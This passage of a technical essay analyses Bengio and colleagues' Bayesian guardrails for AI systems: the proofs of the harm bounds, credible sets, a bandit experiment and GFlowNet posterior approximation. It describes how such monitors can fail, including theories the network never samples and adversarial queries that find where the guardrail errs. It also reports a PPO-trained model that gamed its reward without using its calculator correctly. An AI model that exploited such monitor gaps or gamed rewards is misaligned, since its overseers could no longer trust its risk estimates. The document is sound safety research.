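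A high posterior isn't a reliable sign either, since the rival begins with 99% of the weight and is wrong. A user who accepts the prior can calculate the probability that the current report is too low by adding up the posteriors of all theories that give a higher harm probability than the report. Before the first reading, the sum is 1%. But this is an average over the cases that the prior describes, and if the true theory is the one in the table, the report is certainly too low.

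More computation would not help, since the posteriors in the example are already exact.

With a short list of theories, the user can do better by working out the chance of error under each one. If the rival in the table were true, the rule could never report too low a value, since no theory on the list has a lower harm probability. If the other theory were true, the chance of error after 100 readings would be 0.9%. So whichever theory is true, the rule has at most a 0.9% chance of reporting too low a value after 100 readings. This works because the list is finite and its members are clearly different. An infinite list may contain theories that are arbitrarily hard to tell apart, so there may be no number of readings that is enough for all of them.

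### How long convergence can take

Bengio and colleagues do not prove a rate of convergence for Proposition 3.1. They point out that the log-odds against each rival change in independent steps, so the central limit theorem could give rates if the variances of these steps had a common finite upper limit. The rates would still depend on the divergence between each rival and the true theory, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true theory.

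That divergence measures how differently two theories predict the observations, not how much they disagree about harm. If the rival's signal rate were 0.29 instead of 0.1, with the rest of the table unchanged, the divergence would fall to about 0.00024. The rule would then need around 6,600 readings on average to correct itself, although its report would be just as wrong as before. If the rival's signal rate were also 0.3, the log-odds would never move, and the rule would always report 0.001.

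The requirement that all theories be distinct rules out this last case, but it seems restrictive to me, because it excludes any list with two causal theories that no one can tell apart using passively collected data.

The prior also affects how many readings are needed. If it halves with each extra bit of program length, the true theory's starting log-odds fall by ln 2, or 0.69, for each bit by which it is longer than its rival. At a drift of 0.154 per reading, making up for each bit takes about 4.5 readings. A true theory 1,000 bits longer than its rival would need about 4,500 readings to reach even odds, which might be manageable.

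When there are many rival theories, predicting from only the most probable one can be much worse than averaging the predictions of all of them. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares these two ways of predicting the next observation from a countable set of theories, with the average weighted by posterior probability. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. Ray Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the total expected squared error in the average's predicted probabilities, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w). For the most probable theory, the bound is exponentially larger, on the order of 1/w. Poland and Hutter show that this bound can't be improved in general, even when each theory describes a coin with a different bias.

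For a true theory 1,000 bits long, ln(1/w) is 693, while 1/w is about 10³⁰¹. The second figure is a worst case, but it is discouraging for Proposition 3.3, whose proof applies only once the true theory is the most probable one.

The bound for the average doesn't show when the predictions will converge either. It implies that the expected number of times a predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With a prior w of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 460 times. The errors needn't shrink steadily, so some of those 460 could come very late. The theorem also covers only predictions of observations, so it doesn't apply to harm that never appears in the data.

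### Why the proof needs a countable set

Many ordinary statistical models have uncountably many theories. A sensor's signal rate could be any real number between 0 and 1, and a smooth prior over that range gives each exact rate zero probability. Doob's theorem still applies, but the true theory may now be among its exceptions. Miller defends the theorem as an easy way to show that convergence holds almost everywhere, but he concedes that it can't settle whether convergence holds at any given point.

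This does not matter for the signal rate itself. Freedman showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that when observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior converges on the truth exactly when the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of it. This condition is no longer enough when the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values. Freedman proved that, in this case, for any wrong distribution there is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth and yet leads the posterior to converge on that wrong distribution. He explained that a finite data set contains information about only finitely many values, while the posterior covers all of them. If the prior is badly skewed about the values not yet seen, the data may never correct it.

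Diaconis and Freedman (1986) show in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that Bayesian estimates can also fail to converge on the truth with a type of prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. They were answering Bayesians who had objected that nobody would use a prior like the one above. In their example, the task is to estimate a quantity from measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of otherwise unknown shape. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate ends up near one wrong value about half the time and near its mirror image the other half, while the mean or median of the measurements would converge on the truth. They also cite Freedman's result that, in a topological sense, most combinations of prior and true distribution fail to converge. In such cases, some Bayesians become "more and more convinced of the wrong answer" as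 data accumulate.

More recent work suggests that this is less alarming in practice. Lorraine Schwartz showed in the 1960s that the posterior converges to the truth, in a weak sense, if the prior gives positive probability to the set of theories within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Under weak convergence, the posterior can still favour jagged distributions whose overall shape is right but whose details are wrong. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) reports only one known example in which Schwartz's condition holds but the posterior fails to converge in a stronger sense that rules this out. In that example, due to Andrew Barron, the truth is a uniform distribution, and its rivals divide the same range into many small intervals and put all their probability on half of them. Some rivals happen to cover every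 observation so far, and each of those gives n observations a likelihood 2ⁿ times as high as the truth does.

Bariletto and Walker prove that, in a broad class of models, such a failure requires a prior tailored to the true distribution. A statistician who doesn't know that distribution could hardly construct such a prior by accident. I find this fairly convincing for the problem they study, estimating a distribution from independent observations when Schwartz's condition holds.

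However, it would not restore the harm bound, because the proof of Proposition 3.3 divides by the posterior of the true theory, which is zero under a smooth prior. A posterior that concentrates near the truth helps bound harm only if theories that predict similar observations also give similar harm probabilities, and the sensor example with signal rates of 0.29 and 0.3 shows that they may not.

Bengio avoids the problem by using computer programs as the theories, since there are only countably many of them. Poland and Hutter likewise argue that, from a computational point of view, the largest relevant sets of theories are at most countable. But the proof then requires the set to contain the true theory itself, not just a program that comes very close to it.

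## What remains of the bound when observations depend on one another?

The convergence proof assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A system that acts violates this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. If the pipe controller raises the pressure, its later readings come from a pipe under more strain. If its guardrail blocks every increase, the controller never gets the readings that could show an increase is safe.

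Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results that allow any dependence between observations. These results show only that the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, not that the true theory eventually outweighs the others. Each theory must now give the probability of each observation conditional on all earlier ones. The set of theories must still be countable and contain the true theory, τ*, with a prior above zero. But the theories no longer have to be distinct, so the set can include two causal theories that nobody can tell apart.

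### Why the true theory rarely loses much weight

The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, W = 1/P(τ* | D), which goes up when the true theory loses weight. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of τ* by P(z | τ*, D)/M(z), where M(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to z, weighted by their posteriors. W therefore changes by the inverse factor:

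new W = W × M(z) / P(z | τ*, D).

The true theory generates the observations, so z occurs with probability P(z | τ*, D). To get the expected new value, we multiply each possible new W by this probability and add up the results. The probability cancels, which leaves

expected new W = W × Σ M(z),

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory. M is a probability distribution, so its values over those observations add up to at most 1, and W can't rise in expectation. This is Lemma 4.1 in the paper. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

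In the earlier sensor example, the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and assigns a signal probability 0.3, while the other theory has a prior of 0.99 and assigns a signal probability 0.1. W starts at 100. A signal lowers it to 34, and silence raises it to about 128.3. The expected value after one reading is 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 128.3, or 100 again.

Every probability in this calculation is conditional on the whole past, so the observations may depend on one another in any way. The calculation also holds when the system acts, as long as it chooses its actions using only what it has already seen, because every theory then gives each action the same probability, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

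The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. In an earlier version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose expected price never rises, so nobody can profit on average by holding it. If the share had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100 times its purchase price, an investor could buy it, sell at that point, and make money on average, even if the share became worthless in every other case.

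W starts at 1/P(τ*) and reaches 1/δ times that value only if the posterior of the true theory falls to δ × P(τ*). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This is Proposition 4.2, and the other results follow from it quickly.

In the sensor example, the inequality's bound is close to the actual probability. For δ = 5%, it gives at most a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls to 0.05%, and the actual chance is between 3.8% and 5%. Bengio and colleagues show with a simple example that no tighter bound holds in general. The true theory gives a 1% probability to the first observation being a 1, while its only rival gives it 100%. Both theories treat all later observations as fair coin flips. If the first observation is a 1 and the true theory has a small prior, its posterior drops to about a hundredth of that prior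 and stays there, however many coin flips follow. With independent observations from distinct theories, the true theory's posterior would recover.

### From the posterior to the probability of harm

By Proposition 4.2, P(τ* | D)/(δ × P(τ*)) is at least 1, so multiplying the true probability of harm, h(τ*), by it can't make it smaller. The product P(τ* | D) × h(τ*) is also no larger than the largest such product over all theories. Together these give Proposition 4.3, which holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

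h(τ*) ≤ max over τ of [P(τ | D) × h(τ)] / (δ × P(τ*)).

(The paper uses a supremum, which covers infinite sets too.)

In February 2024 Bengio had proposed rejecting an action if the same product exceeds a threshold for any theory. The inequality determines how low this threshold has to be. Suppose the guardrail has to keep the true risk below 1% with δ = 1%, and the true theory has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. It then has to reject the action if any theory's product exceeds about 10⁻¹⁰.

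Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound and note that dividing by such a small number can give a result far above 1. In the sensor example with δ = 5%, the bound starts at 0.00099/0.0005, or about 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

A better bound is the highest harm probability among the plausible theories, without dividing by anything. These theories form the credible set. We rank all theories by posterior, and a theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all theories ranked at or above it. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives a larger set.

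For the pipe after one quiet reading, the posteriors are 72% for sound, 24% for worn and 4% for cracked. The sound-pipe theory ranks first, so it always belongs to the set. The worn-pipe theory has 24/96, or 25%, of the combined posterior of itself and the theory ranked above it. For the cracked-pipe theory, which ranks last, the share is 4/100, or 4%. With α = 5%, the guardrail excludes the cracked-pipe theory and reports a risk of 1%. With α = 4%, it includes that theory and reports 30%.

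The total posterior can't exceed 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), Proposition 4.2 therefore implies that the true theory stays in the credible set at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Proposition 4.4. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least h(τ*), which gives Proposition 4.5: with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

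h(τ*) ≤ max over the credible set of h(τ).

Most of this method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that imitates a person in an environment that never resets, where a single mistake could change everything that follows. The imitator uses the same kind of credible set, but its theories are about how the person chooses actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person to choose. Theorem 2 shows that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ*), and the proof uses the same inverse posterior. Bengio and colleagues describe Proposition 4.4 as essentially identical to this theorem. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. The harm bound takes a maximum where the imitator takes a minimum, because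 caution means overestimating harm but underestimating how likely the person is to take an action.

### A bound that holds from the start

The result for independent data held only after some unknown number N of observations, whereas Proposition 4.5 holds from the start. The true theory is in the credible set before the first observation because its prior is above α, and the probability that the bound ever fails after that is at most δ. If δ is 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that a guardrail using the bound ever understates the risk. A guardrail with a separate 1% chance of understating the risk at each decision would do so about 10,000 times in a million decisions.

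In the sensor example, the earlier rule first reported a risk of 0.001 and needed 10 or 11 readings on average to correct it to 0.02. With δ = 5% and α just under 0.0005, the credible set initially contains both theories, so the guardrail reports 0.02 from the first reading. There is less than a 5% chance that it ever reports a lower risk.

If the two theories predict the observations equally well, the earlier rule gives 0.001 forever. The credible set, however, still contains the true theory, at 1%, and the guardrail keeps giving 0.02.

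The new guardrail can end even false alarms sooner. When the rival wrongly predicted certain harm, the earlier rule needed about 120 readings to stop reporting 100%. The new guardrail needs about 80, because it drops the rival once its posterior is below α, whatever it predicts. If the true risk is exactly zero, the earlier rule never excludes a theory that predicts harm, but the credible set can.

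However, it excludes the rival only if the observations count against that rival. Proposition 4.5 doesn't imply that the bound will ever tighten. If a guardrail blocks an action that is dangerous according to one theory in the set, and only trying the action could refute that theory, the guardrail may block the action permanently. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues avoids a similar deadlock because it can ask the person when its theories conflict, and each answer is new evidence. Bengio and colleagues mention a mentor as a possible remedy for overcaution, but their theorem doesn't include one.

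The guarantee can also fail permanently. In the coin-flip example, a true theory that loses its weight at the first observation never regains it. If the credible set excludes the theory at that point, the guardrail may keep understating the risk, and later observations would not reveal the mistake.

### How small α has to be

The condition α < δ × P(τ*) is demanding. If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10⁻⁸, so the guardrail must take into account theories with a posterior as low as about one in a hundred million.

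The credible set could contain many theories. Let S be the total posterior of the theories ranked so far. Each further theory in the credible set makes up at least a fraction α of the new total, so S grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α). S starts at the posterior of the top theory and can't exceed 1. If the top theory has a posterior of 0.5, S can at most double, which allows about ln 2/α further theories, or a little over 70 million. If the top theory has a posterior of 0.99, the limit is about 1 million. Cohen and colleagues use a cruder limit of 1/α, or about 100 million here, which holds whatever the posterior of the top theory.

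These figures are upper limits, and the set reaches them only if the posteriors tail off very slowly. But a prior of 2⁻²⁰ is high if theories are computer programs whose prior halves with each bit, since 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. For a true theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α must be near 10⁻³⁰³, and the upper limit on the number of theories has 303 digits. No system could check that many one at a time, so it would need a way to search for the most alarming theory.

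The effect on the amount of data needed is much smaller. With signal rates as in the sensor example, it took about 4,500 readings for the true theory to match the weight of a rival 1,000 bits shorter, and it takes about another 4,500 to exclude that rival from the credible set. Making α a billion times smaller would add only about 135 readings, because the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially with the number of readings.

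Data cannot weaken a rival relative to the true theory if both give the same probabilities to everything observed so far. Suppose a program copies the true theory but adds a clause predicting disaster if the system takes some action it has never tried. If the clause needs k extra bits, the program's prior is 2⁻ᵏ times that of the true theory, and its posterior keeps the same ratio. Even if the true theory has nearly all the remaining weight, the program stays in the credible set as long as 2⁻ᵏ is above α. With δ = 1%, this admits clauses of up to about 26 bits for a true theory of 20 bits, and up to about 1,006 bits for a true theory of 1,000 bits, which is enough to describe a fairly elaborate disaster. The guardrail therefore has to take more complicated imaginary disasters into account when the world is more complicated. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this type of problem, noting that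 a simple theory may fit even an arbitrarily large data set and still treat a harmless action as harmful.

The developers also have to choose α without knowing the prior of the true theory. Suppose they choose 10⁻⁸ because they expect a true theory of about 20 bits. The permitted failure probability is α/P(τ*), which is about 1% if they are right, but it doubles with each additional bit. At 26 bits it is 67%, and at 27 bits it is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory, but say they have no general guidance on how to estimate it.

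They also suggest a partial remedy, in which the system first collects some observations while the person makes all the choices, then treats the resulting posterior as a new prior. If about half the theories confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true theory nearly doubles its weight each time. In the worst case, though, the rivals almost all agree with the true theory and drop out one at a time, so its weight hardly increases. The developers also wouldn't know the new weight, because they don't know which theory is true.

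A tiny α can still be practical. Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on a fictional travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. The probability of a yes to each is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible theories about the agent. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and a uniform prior, the theorem guarantees that the probability of the true theory ever leaving the set is at most about 5 in a billion.

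Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant at three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests. The proven limit on asking for help was too loose to forecast this. For these settings, it caps the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 over that many steps. The imitator did remain cautious for a while. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the theories still in the set gave the same recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used 11%.

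### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the harm bounds in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Their version has ten arms, each with a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one. Each reward varies around this mean with a standard deviation of 1.

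There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. The agent starts with equal weights on all of them and updates its posterior exactly after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. Earlier rewards therefore affect later observations, so the observations aren't independent.

The bandit explodes and kills the agent if a reward exceeds the best arm's mean reward, so arms with higher mean rewards are more dangerous. The mean rewards are whole numbers, so the normal distribution gives the following risks.

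| How far the arm's mean is below the best | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion within 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.3% |

Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the agent dies or the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, which all reject an arm if their estimate of its risk exceeds a threshold C:

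- The first uses the rule for independent data. Its assumptions don't hold here, because the observations are dependent and different hidden lists can predict the same rewards.
- The second uses the highest harm probability in the credible set, as in Proposition 4.5.
- The third uses the average harm probability, weighted by posterior.
- The fourth cheats by using the true hidden list.

The cheating guardrail had no deaths at sufficiently low thresholds, but a moderately high death rate at C = 10%. Those deaths happen because the threshold allows arms whose means are two below the best, not because the guardrail's estimates are wrong. An agent that kept pulling such an arm would die in 44% of episodes. Bengio and colleagues calculate that the agent would die 93% of the time if every pull carried the full 10% risk. The posterior average also prevented all deaths at low thresholds but not at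 higher ones. That is a respectable result for a method that provides no bound, but averaging works best when the prior exactly matches how the experimenters draw the hidden list, as it does in this game.

For the credible-set guardrail, Bengio and colleagues also examined how often the bound held at different values of α. With a large α, the guardrail underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. This can happen because all 1,024 lists start with the same weight, so the list ranked nth has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n lists. With α = 0.1, the credible set at the first step therefore contains only ten lists. Which ten depends on how the program breaks ties, and the true list is probably not among them.

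The theorem guarantees that the bound holds throughout an episode with probability at least about 1 − 1,024α. This is informative only if α is below 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001. Above that, the bound may still hold most of the time, but the theorem does not guarantee it. An α of 0.0001 gives a minimum probability of about 90%, and 0.00001 gives about 99%.

The experiment shows how well the rules work when observations are dependent, but its conditions are hard to obtain elsewhere. The true theory is one of 1,024 candidates, a computer can calculate every posterior exactly, and the experimenters know the true theory's prior, so they can tell which values of α carry a guarantee. Harm is precisely defined, and the agent can't tamper with the record of it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a neural network could approximate the posteriors well enough, or whether a realistic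 set of theories would include the true one.

The bandit example shows that a cautious guardrail can reject arms whose true risk is far below the limit. Suppose the bandit explodes at rewards above 5, and α is small enough for the guarantee to apply. At the start, the credible set contains all 1,024 lists, including the one that is all ones. Under that list, an arm's mean reward is the number of ones in its own list, so an arm with five ones appears to have a 50% chance of exploding. With C = 10%, the guardrail rejects every arm with more than three ones. One of those arms may have a true mean of only 2, which gives it a true risk of 0.13%.

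The guardrail can relax only as evidence removes alarming lists from the credible set, and 25 steps leave little time for that. If a wrong list has an arm's mean off by one, each pull of that arm raises the log-odds against the list by 0.5 on average. With a floor of 99%, the log-odds must reach about 11.5 to remove the list, which takes about 23 pulls of arms on which it differs from the true list.

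## What does more computation buy?

In the bandit experiment, the computer calculated the weight of each of the 1,024 hidden lists exactly, so more computation could not have improved the guardrail. Realistic sets of theories are far too large for this. An exact posterior requires dividing each theory's prior times likelihood by the sum of this product over all theories. The product is often easy to calculate for one theory, but nobody can compute the sum over a set as large as the programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long, of which there are about 10³⁰¹.

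Bengio's claim that guarantees tighten with computation on fixed data therefore depends on how well a computer can approximate the posterior.

### Random walks through the theories

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method in statistics, doesn't need the total because it compares only two theories at a time. In the pipe example, a random walk at the sound-pipe theory picks one of the other two theories at random. If the new theory has a larger product of prior and likelihood, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the current one, which for the cracked pipe is 0.02/0.36, or 1 in 18. In the long run, the walk spends 72% of its steps at the sound-pipe theory, 24% at the worn-pipe theory and 4% at the cracked-pipe theory, which are the exact posteriors.

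When theories are long programs, each step usually changes only a small part of the program, and two good theories may have only bad ones between them. If every route out of a good theory leads through theories a billion times less probable, the walk needs around a billion attempts to leave. It still converges eventually, but after a million steps the result would look stable and leave out the other good theory.

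A mode is a theory, or a cluster of similar theories, with a high posterior. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that good steps for a walk over text are hard to design when the distribution has several modes. Each new question also needs a new walk, which may be far too slow.

### Training a network to sample

Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance. Developers train a neural network to sample directly from the posterior, and can then use it to answer new questions without running a new search. Bengio prefers this to Markov chain Monte Carlo because a network can exploit regularities and generalise to theories it has never evaluated.

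Such a network can be trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which a group including Bengio introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a score called its reward. If the reward is a theory's prior times its likelihood, a perfectly trained network samples theories from the posterior.

For text, Hu and colleagues compare a string s with a longer string s′ that continues it. Let R be the reward for stopping at a string, and let q be the network's probability of a choice. The loss for this pair is

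{ln [R(s) × q(s → s′) × q(stop | s′) / (R(s′) × q(stop | s))]}²,

where q(s → s′) is the probability of writing the extra words. The full objective adds up the losses for all such pairs along a sequence. The loss for a pair is zero when the network outputs the two strings in the same ratio as their rewards, so the total over all theories never enters the calculation.

Suppose a network describes the pipe by listing its defects. It writes nothing for a sound pipe, "worn" for a worn one and "worn, cracked" for a cracked one. Before training, it stops half the time at the start and half the time after "worn", so it outputs the three theories with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. It should output the sound-pipe theory three times as often as the worn-pipe theory but outputs it only twice as often, for a loss of (ln 1.5)², or 0.16. It should output the worn-pipe theory six times as often as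 the cracked-pipe theory but outputs them equally often, for a loss of (ln 6)², or 3.2. Training changes the stopping probabilities to 72% at the start and 86% after "worn", which reduces all the losses to zero. The network then samples the theories with probabilities of 72%, 24% and 4%.

Hu and colleagues tried a similarly simple task, asking GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded every valid number equally taught it to give valid numbers, but they remained very unevenly distributed because the reward did not depend on how evenly they were distributed. With GFlowNet training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

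They then applied the method to reasoning. A language model can easily score a complete text containing a question, some reasoning and an answer, but it is hard for it to sample the reasoning that best connects a given question to a given answer, because that requires a posterior over all possible chains of reasoning. They trained GPT-J to sample from this posterior on addition and subtraction problems with three or four numbers, using a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. They then tested it on new problems, including longer ones.

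| Training method | Accuracy with 3 numbers | With 4 numbers | With 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

The model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, produced sequences that earned high rewards without using the calculator correctly. On another task, classifying film reviews as factual or opinionated, GFlowNet training beat supervised training by 12 percentage points with 20 labelled examples but did slightly worse with 50.

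Hu and colleagues conclude that their method turns computation into better performance without additional data, which is a limited version of what Bengio needs. But most of their experiments measure task accuracy, not distance from the exact posterior. They could measure that distance for the random integers because the correct distribution was known. The reasoning experiments also use the language model's own probabilities as the target, so a perfect sampler would reproduce the model's mistakes about the world. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves inference but not the model's knowledge.

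### Theories that the network never samples

Bengio divides the errors of an approximate posterior into spurious modes, local inaccuracies and missing modes. A spurious mode is an incorrect theory to which the network gives substantial probability. It may cause a false alarm, but it doesn't exclude the correct theory. Training can remove it fairly easily, because the theory appears in the network's own samples and a program can check it against the data. A local inaccuracy is a slightly wrong probability for a theory that the network does sample. Developers can estimate its size from the training errors and allow for it with a confidence interval.

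A missing mode is a theory that has a high posterior but gets almost no weight from the network. If that theory predicts harm, the guardrail can be confidently wrong. Suppose the theory holds 5% of the exact posterior and the network gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹. Drawing it once would take about a billion samples on average, or more than eleven days at 1,000 samples per second. A million samples would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

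A developer can't detect such a theory by measuring errors on the network's own samples. Suppose the network has spread the missing 5% over the other theories in proportion to their posteriors, so that each has about 1.05 times its correct probability. The GFlowNet loss depends only on ratios, and the ratios among these theories are all correct. The loss is therefore zero on every sequence that doesn't contain the missing theory, and the training curve would show a perfect fit.

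The remedy is to train on theories from other sources too. GFlowNets allow this because a network with enough capacity can reduce the loss to zero on all sequences, wherever they come from. Hu and colleagues mixed the network's current samples with samples from a version whose choices were made either more random or less random, and with sequences saved from earlier in training. For the arithmetic task, they started the saved collection with 50 worked solutions. If one sample in a hundred came from an exploratory generator that gave the missing theory a probability of 10⁻⁴, the average wait would fall from a billion samples to a million. But someone has to find a generator that covers the theory, and Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem.

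Bengio suggests using theories that people have already written down, especially in the scientific literature. They would have relatively high priors, because a program can refer to a published theory more briefly than it can describe a new one. If the network sampled all of them, it would miss only theories that people had also missed. That would be a substantial improvement, but it would still leave out the unfamiliar dangers that a very capable system might create. Bengio also proposes continuing to train or sample at run-time when a decision is difficult, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches further from a position. The extra time helps with a missing mode only if the search reaches theories outside the network's usual samples.

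### Averages tolerate errors that maxima do not

How much damage a missing theory does depends on what the guardrail calculates. Total variation distance is a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is also the share of the weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so moving 4% of the weight can change the average by at most 4 percentage points. In general,

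|exact average harm − approximate average harm| ≤ total variation distance.

Suppose a network drops the cracked-pipe theory after the first quiet reading and gives the other two theories probabilities of 75% and 25%. The total variation distance from the exact posterior is 4%. The average probability of harm falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, well within the limit. But the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories falls from 30% to 1%. If the missing theory predicted certain harm and the others predicted none, the maximum would fall from 100% to 0%.

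The credible sets in the theorem for dependent observations make this problem much worse. With a true theory of 20 bits and a 1% chance of failure, the set had to include theories with posteriors as low as about one in a hundred million. Dropping a theory with a posterior that low changes the average by at most about 10⁻⁸, but it can move the maximum from 1 to 0. An approximation that estimates averages very accurately may therefore be useless for this bound.

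A guardrail that takes a maximum needs a limit on the relative error. Suppose the network never understates a theory's posterior by more than a factor of c. Dividing the plausibility parameter α by c then restores the guarantee, because a theory with an exact posterior of at least α has an estimate of at least α/c and stays in the set. A factor of 2 makes little difference, since it at most doubles the limit on the number of theories in the set. But for the theory with a posterior of 5% and an estimate of 10⁻⁹, c would have to be at least 50 million, and tests on the network's own samples can't rule out such an error.

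Using the average avoids this sensitivity, but the average doesn't bound the true risk, as the committee example showed. The average also has to be accurate enough for the threshold. A total variation distance of 4% is too large for a guardrail that has to keep the risk below one in ten thousand.

### What the 2026 convergence results establish

In the 2026 LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a network called the Predictor. Given a context and a statement, it estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true, without listing theories. Its estimate of harm is therefore an average over theories. The guardrail compares the estimated risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

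The Predictor can answer directly or with the help of an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges how probable the steps are, and the system averages the results over several proposals. Averaging over more proposals is another way to use more computation on fixed data. If the proposals are independent, using 100 times as many reduces the random error by a factor of ten. But the average still leaves out any explanation that the Explainer never proposes. As a partial safeguard, the design requires the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever a query mentions someone making it.

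Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the exact posterior (Assumption 4.13). More precisely, they assume that as the training time t increases, an error threshold δ_t shrinks to zero, and so does the share of queries the system will receive in use for which the error is above δ_t.

Proposition 4.14 applies this assumption to overconfident answers. For a small level ρ, such as 2%, an answer counts as overconfident if the Predictor gives less than 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%, or more than 99% when the exact posterior is below 98%. In either case the error is greater than 1%, so once δ_t falls below 1%, every overconfident answer has an error above δ_t. The share of answers with errors that large tends to zero, so overconfident answers become rare as training continues. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

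The guarantee is also distributional, meaning it limits how often the Predictor is overconfident but not on which queries. If one answer in a million is overconfident, a system that handles a billion queries a day would give about 1,000 overconfident answers daily. A guardrail could misjudge every dangerous action and still be right on 99.999% of queries if one proposed action in 100,000 is dangerous. An attacker could also look for queries on which the guardrail fails, and Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the scope of their results.

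Proposition 4.16 concerns statements that the observations eventually show to be true or false. More computation brings the Predictor's answer closer to the exact posterior given the current data, and more data brings that posterior closer to its infinite-data limit. With enough of both, the Predictor's error rate as a classifier approaches that of the limiting posterior. Because this result requires more data as well as more computation, it doesn't support a claim about computation alone.

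Most statements about harm will never be settled so clearly. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider statements such as "the exact posterior probability of this harm is below 1%". Even if the harm remains uncertain, the data and prior make this statement true or false, so a sufficiently long calculation could settle it. Until then, a guardrail can allow for approximation error by using a stricter threshold. If the error is at most 0.3 percentage points, requiring an estimate below 0.7% keeps the exact probability below 1%. But the convergence assumption doesn't give the size of the error at any particular time, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

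The error rate need not fall steadily either, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In the pipe example, suppose the network misses the cracked-pipe theory but gives 4% to a spurious theory about a faulty valve, which also predicts harm with probability 30%. By luck, the average is still 1.5% and the maximum is still 30%. Further training removes the spurious theory, because the network keeps sampling it and it doesn't fit the data. The average then falls to 0.3% and the maximum to 1%, so the extra computation makes the guardrail less safe until training finds the cracked-pipe theory.

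This pattern may be common, since training on a network's own samples corrects spurious modes more readily than missing ones. The estimate would then tend to lose its false alarms before it gains the true alarms it was missing.

If the Predictor converges, its guardrail becomes as safe in the limit as one that uses the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove this in an appendix as a baseline, and give a separate bound on dangerous predictors that applies before convergence.

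### How hard approximation can be

Even if an estimate is guaranteed to converge given unlimited computation, getting close to the right answer could take longer than any computer could run. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilistic models, is NP-hard, even when the answer is allowed to be off by a fixed amount, as long as that amount is below one half. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, for which nobody has found one.

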